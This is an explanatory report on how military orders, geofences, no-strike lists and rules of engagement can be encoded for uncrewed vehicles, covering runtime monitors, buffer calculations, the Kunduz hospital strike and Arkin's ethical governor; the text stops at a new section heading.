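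The third mission sends armed vehicles after pirates who are trying to seize a merchant ship. The vehicles search for the pirates, approach them and warn them, but attack only if a human commander has confirmed who the pirates are and has ordered lethal force. This mission needs loops because the vehicles may have to repeat a step, and the researchers used human checkpoints to help keep the vehicles from getting stuck in a loop.

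In the last mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. The order has two versions. In the first, the vehicles sense a threat and respond at once, which results in an attack on a friendly or neutral ship and a war crime. In the second, the vehicles must compare the signals with other information about the ship, and a human must authorise lethal force. The vehicles then report the threat and begin searching for whoever is behind it.

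The comparison makes a good case for that extra step, but the researchers designed both the trap and the order that avoids it. It provides no evidence about how often a real vehicle would identify a ship correctly. At the time of the report, the team had run an eight-phase version of the sailor mission in simulation, with people taking part interactively. The report asks whether "qualified robots" can "correctly follow human orders" and answers yes. That answer is convincing for the logic of the orders. For sensors, weather and enemies it depends heavily on the word "qualified", and the researchers themselves recommend a qualification process that did not yet exist. (Raytheon, which makes weapons, funded the work and took part in it.)

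### RECITAL and Operationalized Intent

McDermott and Folds start from the messages that accompany a task, rather than from the task itself as the grammar and the ontology do. Rules of engagement, commander's intent and the transfer of authority (who is in control of what) normally reach a subordinate separately, and they believe this is a common cause of failures, although they give no figures. They propose a language that would combine all three, called RECITAL (Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language).

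Their main example is a search for sea mines. An uncrewed aircraft from the USS Coronado breaks down, and the crew has to take over an experimental one from the USS San Diego. The replacement can also neutralise mines automatically, which its new operators are not used to. They need to know when control passes to them, which rules govern the new capability, and what the commander wanted from the search. If the order covers only one or two of these, the crew could use the capability without authority, or leave it idle when the commander would have wanted it used.

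RECITAL is still a concept with a prototype interface, and it has no grammar like C2LG's. Much of its design is for human readers, who can view the same mission at six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to the complete logs. McDermott and Folds thought it impractical to give software rules and intent as free text, because that would require language processing "far in excess of what is currently available". Their article came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Software now reads free text far better, and the Pentagon's prize challenge depends on that ability, but planning software still needs the text converted into a form it can calculate with.

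In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a dissertation at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, Schneider (2020) focuses on a narrower part of intent, how an operator wants a task done. He found that most research on human intent concerned what the operator wants to do, and little concerned how. The "how" becomes more important as an aircraft's software gains more ways to carry out a task. At the river, two aircraft could both inspect the bridge, one with a single fast pass and the other with four slow ones.

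Schneider represents this as a hierarchy of quality goals and a list of execution constraints. In the river mission, the quality goals might include speed, image quality and fuel economy, and a constraint might be a minimum height above the villagers. The order of the goals can change with the situation. The operator may care most about image quality at 04:45 and about speed at 05:50.

The operator doesn't have to write any of this down during the mission. Schneider wanted the software to estimate the current ranking from the situation, and he tested the idea with people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft. He describes the accuracy of the estimates as "heuristically acceptable", meaning that he judged it by rules of thumb and not by an established standard. He also wanted the ranking to be visible to the operator. Earlier assistants for pilots and commanders stored their estimate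 of the operator's intent in a form the operator could not read, which made errors difficult to correct.

RECITAL would therefore carry a commander's decisions down to the vehicle, whereas Operationalized Intent lets the vehicle's software infer its operator's preferences. If the two were used together, a RECITAL message could let the aircraft choose the order of the crossings, and a quality ranking could guide how they behave at each one. But an estimated preference should not be able to loosen a written limit, so even if the operator seems to be in a great hurry, the aircraft would still need permission to fly over the hospital.

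### The river order, field by field

The table encodes the bridge-and-fords mission in a simplified notation that borrows from both the grammar and the mission graph. The measurements are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the planning software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasker | River sector headquarters | Sends reports there |
| Taskee | Aircraft 1, 2 and 3 | Divides the work among them |
| Task | Determine whether a crossing is usable | Selects an inspection routine |
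| Usable | Ford: water under 40 cm; bridge: deck unbroken; both: at least 90% sure | Decides when to stop looking |
| Where | Bridge, upstream ford, downstream ford | Generates possible routes |
| End-when | Report by 06:00 | Rejects plans that finish later |
| Negative tasks | Do not enter hospital airspace or artillery airspace | Rejects routes that enter either |
| Preference | Villagers use the bridge if it is usable | Ranks the plans that remain |
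| After success | Report the result; go to the next crossing without an answer | Selects the next goal |
| After failure | Return to base; give the task to another aircraft | Selects the next goal |
| After exception | Go to another crossing; try again by 05:45 | Selects the next goal |
| Why | Enable evacuation of villagers | Stores and displays the text |

Writing the order in this notation requires some choices that the original left open. "The bridge is the first choice" now refers to the villagers' route, so the aircraft may look at a ford first if that saves time. The closed areas still need exact shapes and heights, and the preference needs a number before a planner can weigh it against anything else.

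The person filling in the form can also confuse the three outcomes. If an aircraft finds that the bridge has collapsed, its inspection is a success, because the commander now has a firm answer. Someone who treats the collapse as a failure would send a healthy aircraft home. Fog is an exception, because the aircraft has no answer.

Every field except the last, the "why", changes what the aircraft do. The planner would produce the same plan if someone deleted the "why" or changed it to "enable a tank company to cross", even though a tank can drive through deeper water than a child can wade and needs a much stronger bridge. Other work has the same weakness. C2LG has a place for the purpose, but its own example leaves it empty. RECITAL treats the purpose as an input but has no algorithm that uses it. The Mission Execution Ontology includes an intended outcome but leaves the conditions for success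 in separate documents.

### Making the "why" operative

A stated purpose affects a plan only if it is used to make a decision. C2LG offers a simple way to do this, because every task has a label. The "why" of the reconnaissance could refer to the label of the evacuation, so that if headquarters cancelled the evacuation, the software could cancel the flight as well. The evacuation order would have to be in the same system and the planner would have to follow the reference, but the software wouldn't need to understand villages or rivers.

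To do more, the entry needs conditions that the software can test, a source of information for each, and an action to go with it. The river order could replace its single phrase with these lines:

```
WHY
  needed while:    villagers are still waiting to cross
  source:          sector headquarters; aircraft cameras
  satisfied by:    one crossing confirmed usable on foot
  if not needed:   report and return
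```

"Satisfied by" helps the planner choose between plans. If each aircraft spends the whole hour on a different crossing, the commander may receive three uncertain answers at 06:00. Sending all three to the clearest ford might produce one reliable answer, which serves the villagers better. The line also lets the planner accept a crossing that the order's author didn't know about. For example, an aircraft may come across a footbridge that is missing from the map. A planner that works only from the three crossings in the "where" field wouldn't inspect it. A planner that tests for any crossing usable on foot could report it, if its software can recognise a footbridge.

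"Needed while" covers the case in which the villagers have already left by another road, but it could also lead the aircraft to stop too early. At 05:30 its camera may show empty streets because everyone is sheltering indoors. If the aircraft acted on that image alone, it would end the inspection while people still needed the crossing. It would be safer to have the aircraft report the empty streets and continue the inspection until headquarters confirms that the villagers have gone.

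## How do boundaries and no-strike lists become limits a vehicle will not cross?

The encoded river order closes the hospital airspace and the artillery airspace, but the planning software can't reject a route through them until someone enters both areas as shapes with coordinates, heights and times. Someone also has to decide how far outside each area the aircraft should stay, because its navigation system never gives its exact position and it needs room to turn.

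### From a line on the map to a data record

Armies already write airspace orders as separate fields. The form in Army Study Guide's *Airspace Control Order*, a reference page for American soldiers, has numbered lines for the reporting unit, the type of airspace, its start and end times, its outline and its coordinates. Another line records whether the order establishes or cancels the area.

Software can use most of these fields directly. A geofence is a virtual boundary that a vehicle's software enforces. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis of a neural network that flies an aircraft, lists the usual ways to define one: a polygon with a latitude and longitude for each corner, a rectangle between two latitudes and two longitudes, or a point and a distance from it.

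Some areas change during a mission. *SkyTrakx* (2020), a toolkit for simulating drone traffic, defines a volume of airspace as a list of regions, each paired with a time. An area that covers the whole valley until 05:15 and only the north bank until 07:00 would need two entries. The definition assumes all vehicles share one clock. Many drones set their clocks by satellite, but an ordinary onboard clock drifts by well under a second in ninety minutes, so jamming the satellite signal is a much bigger problem for position than for timing.

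The U.S. Air Force's open-source planning software, UxAS, provides an example of a complete record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Project for multi-UAV cooperative decision making* describes about thirty small programs, called services, that exchange messages. Some plan routes, while others check mission requests or assign tasks to vehicles and order them. An XML file defines the fields, units and default values of every message.

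UxAS has one message for an area to stay inside and another for an area to stay outside. With invented values and slightly simplified, the hospital airspace would look like this:

```
KeepOutZone
  ZoneID            7
  Label             hospital airspace
  Boundary          circle, 400 m around the main building
  MinAltitude       0 m above ground
  MaxAltitude       300 m above ground
  StartTime         04:00
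  EndTime           08:00
  AffectedAircraft  1, 2, 3
  Padding           170 m
```

Each line can cause a different error. Suppose the hospital stands on ground 250 metres above sea level. If the software reads the 300-metre ceiling as a height above sea level, it closes only the lowest 50 metres, and an aircraft could fly over the hospital at 60 metres above the ground without breaking the rule. If headquarters sends a fourth aircraft at 05:00 and nobody adds it to the list, the zone doesn't apply to it. If someone forgets to enter a ceiling and the software defaults to zero, the zone would have no height.

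The record has no field for the authority that closed the airspace, which people need to know when they want to reopen it. The artillery's headquarters closed the airspace near the guns, and only that headquarters knows whether the guns are about to fire. If an officer at river sector headquarters cancels the zone to shorten a route, the software cannot distinguish that message from a cancellation sent by the artillery. An operator could type the authority's name into the label, but the planner doesn't use the label.

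### Limits on movement and limits on force

A shape on the map can restrict where a vehicle goes or what anyone may shoot at, or it can permit something. Soldiers learn these differences when they learn the map symbols. In a data file the shapes all look like polygons, so the file has to record what each one does.

| Measure | Effect on the three aircraft's movement | Effect on the use of force |
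|---|---|---|
| Operating area | They must stay inside | None |
| Hospital airspace | They must stay out | None |
| Hospital's entry on the no-strike list | None | Forbids attacking the hospital |
| Artillery airspace | They must stay out | Keeps aircraft away from the shells, but authorises no particular shot |
| Air corridor | They may use it | None |
| No-fire area | None | Forbids firing into it without approval from the headquarters that set it, with an exception for self-defence |
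| Engagement area | None | Marks where the commander plans to destroy an enemy force |

The last row is the easiest to misread. An engagement area is part of a battle plan, and the rules of engagement still apply inside it. An engineer could mistake it for permission to attack anything there, including any civilians.

*Prefix*, a machine-readable list of codes for American airspace measures, includes the air corridor, a route that aircraft may use. If a corridor crosses the hospital airspace, the planner has one record that permits the flight and another that forbids it. The safest default is to treat the overlap as closed until whoever controls the hospital airspace opens it. Under this rule, the aircraft can fly anywhere in the operating area that isn't closed.

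Stay-in and stay-out areas also fail differently when the map is incomplete. If the file contains only closed areas, the aircraft may fly over any clinic left out of it. If the aircraft must stay within a narrow strip along the river, a missing clinic matters only if it lies in the strip. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) recommends combining both kinds of area in cities, and also describes fences that software creates during the flight, such as a sphere around another drone.

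A proposal for civilian marine robots, NOC's *MAS-DT refactor region and exclusion zones into primitives in planning_configuration*, would put all areas into one list and give each shape an instruction such as "stay_inside" or "stay_outside". One wrong word would then turn a forbidden area into the only place the vehicle may go. A simple check of the launch site before launch would catch many such mistakes. If the site is in a forbidden area, or outside the area the vehicle must stay inside, somebody has probably made an error.

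### Discarding routes before take-off

The planner is the first place to enforce a limit. It generates possible routes and throws away any that enter a closed area while the closure is in force. It has to check the whole route, including the stretches between waypoints.

An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres in ten seconds. If the software tests its position only once every ten seconds, a route could cross the corner of the hospital airspace without any tested point falling inside. A light headwind could also cause a violation by delaying an aircraft whose permitted route leaves an area only one minute before it closes.

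Some planners divide the ground into a grid and give each cell a number for how undesirable it is to cross. JAUS, a family of standard messages for uncrewed vehicles, has messages for changing such a map. OpenJAUS's *AddNoGoZone* documents the message that adds a closed area as a list of corners, and its *RemoveNoGoZone* documents the message that removes the area. After removal, the cells return either to their normal values or to an "uncertain" state with zero confidence. The second option is more cautious, because lifting a ban gives the planner no information about what is now on the ground.

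The removal message has a single field, the number of the zone. According to its description, if the number is zero, "all zones will be reported". That wording would suit a message that requests a list of zones, and someone may have copied it from one. In a message that deletes zones it is alarming, because one developer could take zero to mean "delete everything" while another treats it as an error. The same message could then erase every closed area on one make of drone and none on another.

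### Overriding the vehicle in flight

An aircraft can enter a closed area even if its planned route avoided it. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* lists imprecise fences, satellite-navigation failures, bad weather and faulty actuators (the motors that move the control surfaces) as possible causes. So a second program, the runtime monitor, tracks the aircraft in flight and can correct or block its commands.

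A monitor needs to predict when the aircraft will cross the fence, because one that only tests whether the aircraft is inside reacts too late. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a monitor that measures the shortest distance to each side of the fence and estimates the time until the aircraft crosses it. That monitor ran in the ground station, where it could communicate with the remote pilot, an arrangement that works only while the radio link does. For a mission that has to continue under jamming, the monitor needs to be on the aircraft and have the authority to act without a pilot.

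What a vehicle should do as it nears a boundary depends on the type of vehicle. *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen* (2024), a German article on preventing errors in uncrewed vehicles, describes a rule that predicts when a ground robot is about to enter a closed area and slows it down so it has time to plan another path. A fixed-wing aircraft can slow down only a little before it stalls. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes an underwater vehicle following an enemy submarine into a prohibited marine reserve. The vehicle would either abandon the mission and go home or refer the decision to a commander, as the captain of a crewed submarine might. Referring the decision takes time, so the vehicle also needs a safe way to wait.

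A control barrier function determines more precisely when the monitor should step in. The function, written h, is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. Whenever h is zero or more, the vehicle must also have some command available that will keep h from falling below zero. Distance to the fence alone does not meet this condition, because an aircraft ten metres from the fence and heading straight for it at 25 metres per second still has a positive distance, but no command can keep it from crossing.

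Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get round this by simulation. At each moment, their software calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a fixed backup manoeuvre at once. For a geofence, the manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The software sets h according to the smallest safety margin along that simulated turn, so h reaches zero at the last point from which the turn would still succeed. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

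u = (1 − λ) × u(pilot) + λ × u(backup), where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, λ is the monitor's share of the control, and the constant β sets how late the monitor steps in. If h is in seconds and β is 0.2, the monitor has about 2% of the control at h = 20, which the pilot would hardly notice, 37% at h = 5, and all of it at h = 0. Many similar systems instead solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest safe command. Blending takes less computing, which helps with a system as complicated as an aircraft.

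### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

Singletary and his co-workers installed the monitor on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and flew it at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits. The monitor completed all fourteen test points over five flights.

In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. The monitor banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about 25 seconds the pilot kept trying to roll towards the forbidden side, and the monitor cancelled most of each command. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to cross the fence, descend below a minimum altitude and break a limit on acceleration. The jet never crossed the fence or dropped below the minimum altitude.

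The jet did exceed the acceleration limit, by fractions of a g. The monitor had limited the commands correctly, but the real actuators overshot because they were more complicated than the software's model of them. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee depends on the model. That model treats the jet as a single point and leaves out the wind. Wind matters more to a small drone flying at 25 metres per second than to a fighter. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the monitor. A stronger monitor would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

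The results are impressive for a full-sized aircraft, and a pilot trying to cross the fence is a demanding test. But the fence was a single straight line, so the tests show little about how the monitor would behave in a narrow gap between two closed areas. The monitor's developers also ran the evaluation, with Air Force funding, and Singletary heads a company that turns this kind of research into products.

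When planning software replaces the pilot, the monitor should report to the software which limit it enforced, so that the software can drop the route. A pilot feels the monitor push back and understands why, but software that receives no report may keep sending the aircraft towards the upstream ford while the monitor keeps turning it away. The aircraft could then fly up and down the fence until it runs low on fuel.

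### Requests that software shortens

Operators can also ask for something unsafe mid-flight. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) treat such commands as requests. An operator might say "go right", make a gesture or press a button. The software infers which of a few small movements the operator wants and assigns a confidence level to that inference. In their example, a sideways movement is at most one metre and a climb at most half a metre.

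The software then predicts the path and checks it against the terrain, other drones, closed areas and the drone's own limits. If the path is unsafe, it shortens the path step by step along the same line until the remaining part is safe. If no part is safe, it rejects the request. A monitor keeps checking while the drone moves, and makes it stop and hover if something changes.

Each movement must also stay within a small sphere around a point called the anchor, with a radius of five metres in the example. The anchor moves with every new command, so the sphere limits only a single request. Twenty requests to go forward could take the drone twenty metres, and only the geofence and the terrain limit the total distance.

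Shortening works well for small adjustments because the operator can see the result and try again. It is less suitable for a larger order. If an aircraft sent to inspect a ford stops two thirds of the way there, at the edge of a closed area, it has no pictures of the ford, and headquarters needs to know that.

Nelson and colleagues tested a prototype in the laboratory, using a simple simulated drone in a three-dimensional display. When they introduced obstacles during a movement, the software stopped or shortened the movement. They describe the work as a first step and report no success rates. The model doesn't yet account for wind, drift in satellite navigation or radio delay. The test is good evidence that the logic can run, but almost no evidence of how often a real drone would stay out of a real closed area.

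### How wide the buffer has to be

A fence on the map marks airspace the aircraft must not enter, so the software has to keep the aircraft some distance outside it. In the river mission, the hospital airspace and the artillery airspace lie 800 metres apart, and the direct route to the upstream ford runs between them.

Three distances make up the buffer. The first is the error in the aircraft's position. With good satellite navigation this might be 10 metres. Under jamming the aircraft has to estimate its position from its speed, heading and cameras, and the error might grow to 300 metres. The second is the distance the aircraft covers before it reacts. At 25 metres per second, it travels 50 metres during a two-second delay.

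The third is the room it needs to turn. An aircraft heading straight at the fence needs one turn radius to come parallel to it. For a level turn, the radius is

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 25 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, this gives 625 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 110 metres.

| | Satellite navigation working | Satellite navigation jammed |
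|---|---|---|
| Position error | 10 m | 300 m |
| Distance covered during the delay | 50 m | 50 m |
| Turn radius | 110 m | 110 m |
| Buffer around each area | 170 m | 460 m |
| Open width left in the 800 m gap | 460 m | None |

With navigation working, the two buffers take up 340 metres of the gap and leave plenty of room. Under jamming, the fences stay where they are, but the buffers would need 920 metres, which closes the gap. The part of the aircraft's orders that deals with failure should cover what it does if it then has no route to a crossing.

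Neither banking more steeply nor removing the delay is enough on its own to open the gap. Banking at 45 degrees cuts the turn radius to about 64 metres, but the two buffers still add up to 828 metres. Removing the delay instead brings the total to 820. Slowing to 15 metres per second works, because the turn radius depends on the square of the speed. Each buffer then falls to 370 metres, which leaves a gap of 60 metres, but many small fixed-wing aircraft can't fly that slowly. At the original speed, the gap opens once the position error falls below 240 metres, so a better camera-based navigation system may help more than a more agile aircraft.

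Adding the three distances assumes the worst case, with the aircraft flying directly at the fence. An aircraft flying along the middle of the gap, parallel to both fences, doesn't need the full turning allowance. A planner that took this into account would find a usable strip 100 metres wide, even under jamming. But the aircraft would need about 220 metres to turn around, so it could not safely turn back once inside the strip, and a cautious planner would probably still reject the route.

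The sum also leaves out the wind. A 10-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the fence would add roughly another 100 metres, because it carries the aircraft along during the delay and the turn. The monitor calculates h from the position it is given, so if that position is 300 metres wrong, its fence will be 300 metres from the real one.

Sending false satellite signals is more dangerous than jamming the real ones, because the navigation system may then report an error of 10 metres when the true error is 300. The planner keeps the small buffer, the gap appears open, and the aircraft flies through the hospital airspace while every onboard check shows it outside.

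### How a place gets onto a no-strike list

The no-strike list, which protects the hospital from attack, has its own procedure. In the American forces, an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3160.01, sets out this procedure and also covers how to estimate harm to civilians.

The regional combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for American operations in each part of the world, compile the no-strike lists. Their intelligence staffs look for protected places in imagery and databases, and take information from other government departments, allies and aid organisations. A medical charity, for example, may send the coordinates of its hospital so that the staff can add it to the list. The staff record each place's location and function in a targeting database, which units use when they plan strikes.

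The instruction sorts protected places into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, places of worship and embassies, and the other includes ordinary civilian places such as housing. A separate restricted target list contains valid military targets that commanders may attack only under certain conditions, for example because an attack could damage something nearby. A program that merged this list with the no-strike list would either forbid lawful attacks or, much worse, treat a hospital as a target that may be attacked under certain conditions.

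The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, designates the entries on the alliance's no-strike list, and may do so for reasons of policy as well as law. Germany recorded a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, to make it "crystal clear" that not every attack on a listed place would break the law.

Each entry on a no-strike list should therefore include the reason it is there. If policy put a bridge on the list, a senior official can take it off. The Geneva Conventions protect hospitals, but a hospital can lose that protection if an enemy uses it for acts harmful to the other side, generally only after a warning has gone unheeded. An onboard program has no good way to judge any of this, so the vehicle should treat every entry as closed to attack. The recorded reason is for the people who can change the entry.

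### The hospital at Kunduz

Forces can still attack a place that is on the no-strike list. Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had given American forces its coordinates a few days earlier. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military's investigation that November. U.S. Central Command released a redacted version of the report in April 2016.

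The gunship took off 69 minutes early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, to help troops who were thought to be under fire. During the flight, an electronics fault stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages, so nobody could send the crew the list. The crew then moved to a more distant orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, which made their targeting system less accurate.

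They intended to strike a government building that the Taliban had seized. When they entered its coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres away. They looked nearby for a large building that fitted the radioed description, and settled on the hospital.

Headquarters at Bagram could still have stopped the attack. A minute before firing, the crew reported the coordinates of the building they were about to hit, which were the hospital's. Bagram had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by telephone about twelve minutes into the attack, but headquarters took another seventeen minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

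Software can compare a pair of coordinates with a list quickly and reliably, and an automatic check at Bagram would very likely have raised an alarm. The check has to cover the point the crew is actually aiming at, just before firing, because only that point matched the list. A check during planning would have missed the error, since the intended target's coordinates belonged to a different building and would have passed.

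The check also needs the outline of the site. If the list stores a hospital as one point at the main gate, a ward 150 metres away may not match. The software also needs a rule for a missing list. At Kunduz, the aircraft fired its guns even though it didn't have the list. A designer could prevent an armed vehicle from firing unless it holds a current list, but commanders would then worry about leaving troops without support because a file failed to load. It is much easier to accept a rule that stops an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft from taking off without its zone file.

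### Keeping the limits up to date

An uncrewed aircraft can follow only the version of the no-strike list it carries, which may be out of date. Suppose the hospital near the river moves to a school at 05:00, but the aircraft took off at 04:30 with the old location on board and jamming prevents them from receiving a new file. They will avoid the empty building and may fly low over the patients.

One partial answer is to put an issue time and an expiry time on every entry. An expired entry doesn't prove that the hospital has gone, so it is safer for the software to keep the area closed and report that the entry is out of date. It may also be safer to make limits harder to remove than to add. The aircraft could accept a new closed area from any authenticated friendly headquarters, but accept a cancellation only from the headquarters that set it. However, an enemy who gained access to one headquarters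 could then close so many areas that the aircraft had nowhere left to fly.

Ideally, the hospital could identify itself. A red cross on the roof identifies it to a pilot in daylight, but not in fog. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem that software can read and verify, and published a report on the idea in 2022. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the states party to the Geneva Conventions, encouraged the committee to continue. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, began work on a common format.

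The emblem's main purpose is to protect hospitals' computers and data from cyberattack. It would identify a server as belonging to a medical service, but it would not give an aircraft the location of a building. A version that included a location could reach a drone with a suitable data link faster than a no-strike list entry that has to pass through several headquarters. Some hospitals would hesitate to broadcast their position, since armed groups sometimes attack medical staff deliberately. The receiving software would also have to detect forged emblems, because a fighter could otherwise use one to protect an ammunition store.

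## Can rules of engagement be written as code?

Engineers have encoded rules of engagement (ROE) several times since the mid-2000s. Software handles the structure of the rules fairly well, including who holds which permission, which prohibition overrides it, and what happens when neither applies. Words such as "hostile", "excessive" and "distress" are much harder, because somebody has to decide whether they fit the facts before the code can use them. An aircraft can measure its distance from the edge of a closed area, but ROE often depend on what somebody else is doing and why, which no sensor measures directly.

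### What the rules contain

Armed forces keep most of their real ROE secret, so officers from different countries have trouble discussing them. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains an unclassified set that any country can adapt. Its rules combine law, policy and operational needs. The law of armed conflict sets the outer limit. A government can set a stricter policy, for example by forbidding any attack that its planners expect to harm children. A force can narrow the rules further for operational reasons, as when it bans warning shots.

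Each rule is a prohibition, a restriction or a permission, and the handbook groups the rules into numbered series. Series 23 covers warning shots, series 52 aerial reconnaissance, and series 63 sensors and illumination. Where a rule contains the word "SPECIFY", the drafter fills in details such as a range, a weapon type or a nationality. If an action isn't in the ROE, commanders must assume they have no authority for it, apart from self-defence and ordinary freedom of navigation and overflight. Software that permitted unlisted actions by default would break this rule. The three aircraft at the river may therefore need permission to reconnoitre even though they are unarmed.

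ROE change during an operation. A commander who finds them unclear or unsuitable has to ask higher authority at once, and the handbook supplies message formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a change. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but can't loosen them. A senior commander can also retain a rule, so that subordinates need that commander's approval to use it. The approval may cover one case, or a whole period, area or mission. A rule in software therefore needs a version, an issuing authority and a field for whoever has to approve its use, as well as a condition and an action.

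Cole and colleagues start from the position that ROE do not limit the right of people and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack, unless a rule expressly does so. Some countries let a commander restrict this right, some treat defending one's unit as a duty, and some keep self-defence out of their ROE altogether. Under their handbook, troops may use force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough, and the force must not exceed what the threat requires.

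The right of individual self-defence protects a person's life, but an uncrewed boat has nobody on board. A self-defence exception in its code could let it use force against people to save equipment. Lawyers may argue over whether such a boat counts as a "unit", but the handbook's separate rules for protecting property look like a safer starting point.

### The Sanremo rules as an ontology

Numbered rules with blanks to fill in look well suited to code. Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues (2015) encoded the Sanremo set in *Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules as constraints* to help staffs choose between courses of action. ROE vary between countries and usually appear in manuals that somebody has to interpret. The researchers built an ontology to represent the rules and a general situation, so that software could apply the rules to each course of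 action automatically.

They used SWRL, a language in which a rule has conditions on the left and a conclusion on the right. An invented rule about searchlights might look like this:

```
Action(?a) ∧ illuminates(?a, ?v) ∧ NeutralVessel(?v) → Prohibited(?a)
```

A rule can be written as "if action a lights up vessel v, and v is neutral, then a is prohibited." This form suits prohibitions well, but it suits the handbook's default less well. The handbook forbids whatever the ROE leave out, while this language, like the one behind the naval mission ontology, treats a missing fact as unknown. The programmer therefore has to add a separate check that rejects any action for which it finds no permission.

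Software can also catch some drafting errors. Every set of ROE drawn from the handbook must include rules on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the chosen rule forbids the activity. A program can instantly spot a missing rule. For a coalition, it could list every action that one partner's rules permit and another's forbid. Santos and colleagues evaluated their approach by encoding the handbook. This test is good evidence that the rules fit the notation, but it doesn't measure whether officers make better decisions with the program's help.

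Keeping ROE separate from tactics also helps. *Modeling rules of engagement in computer generated forces* (Evertsz, Ritter and colleagues, 2007) describes ROE3, a tool for simulated fighters in which the ROE constrain the choices that the tactics produce. Analysts can run the same tactics under different ROE and see what changes. On a real vehicle, this separation would let a headquarters change a rule without rewriting the flight software.

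### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used a similar separation for an armed robot. In 2009 they described a prototype "ethical governor", which they developed with U.S. Army funding and named after the device that regulates a steam engine. The prototype sits between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that would carry out the attack.

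The governor stores each constraint as a record. The record shows whether the constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active, and its logical form. One prohibition protects cultural property:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

Constraints from the laws of war go into long-term memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Constraints from the ROE for a particular mission go into short-term memory. When the robot's controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

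1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "target is within the kill zone". The design gives each identification a certainty value, which has to reach a threshold that someone sets before the mission.
2. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, it blocks the attack, even though nothing prohibits it.
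4. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would do the least harm without breaking a prohibition.
5. It compares that harm with a ceiling that depends on the target's priority. If the harm is too high, it tries the next weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

Only one path through these steps ends in an attack, so the default is to withhold force. But the obligations fit poorly with the Sanremo handbook, where ROE permit, restrict and forbid, and tasks come from the operation order. The governor has no category for force that a commander may use but need not. A permission alone never leads to an attack, but once an obligation applies and the harm is below the ceiling, the robot attacks unless an operator intervenes. A human commander with the same authority could decide that a convoy wasn't worth attacking.

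The ceiling on collateral damage comes from a table with five levels of military necessity. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin's team called the values purely hypothetical. The law forbids harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but at level 5 the table has no entry for excessive harm.

The team demonstrated the governor in simulation, with an uncrewed aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers attended a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because of the prohibition on attacking cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a 500-pound bomb and shifted the release point until neither building would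 be damaged, though the people in the taxi might still die.

That outcome depends on the order of the search. The program starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result. In the simulation's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile had a 20% chance and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the program would stop before considering it. Firing all four missiles on board would have given about a 59% chance of success, if the shots were independent. The programmers had already settled the hard question of whether to accept those odds to save the people in the taxi when they chose the search order.

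The aircraft identified its targets correctly in both scenarios, so the scenarios tested the governor's logic but not its perception. Nobody tried to surrender, and no civilian mourners stood among the soldiers at the funeral. The algorithm has a branch for people who surrender or are wounded, but sensors would first have to recognise them. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of their research.

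### Rules with exceptions

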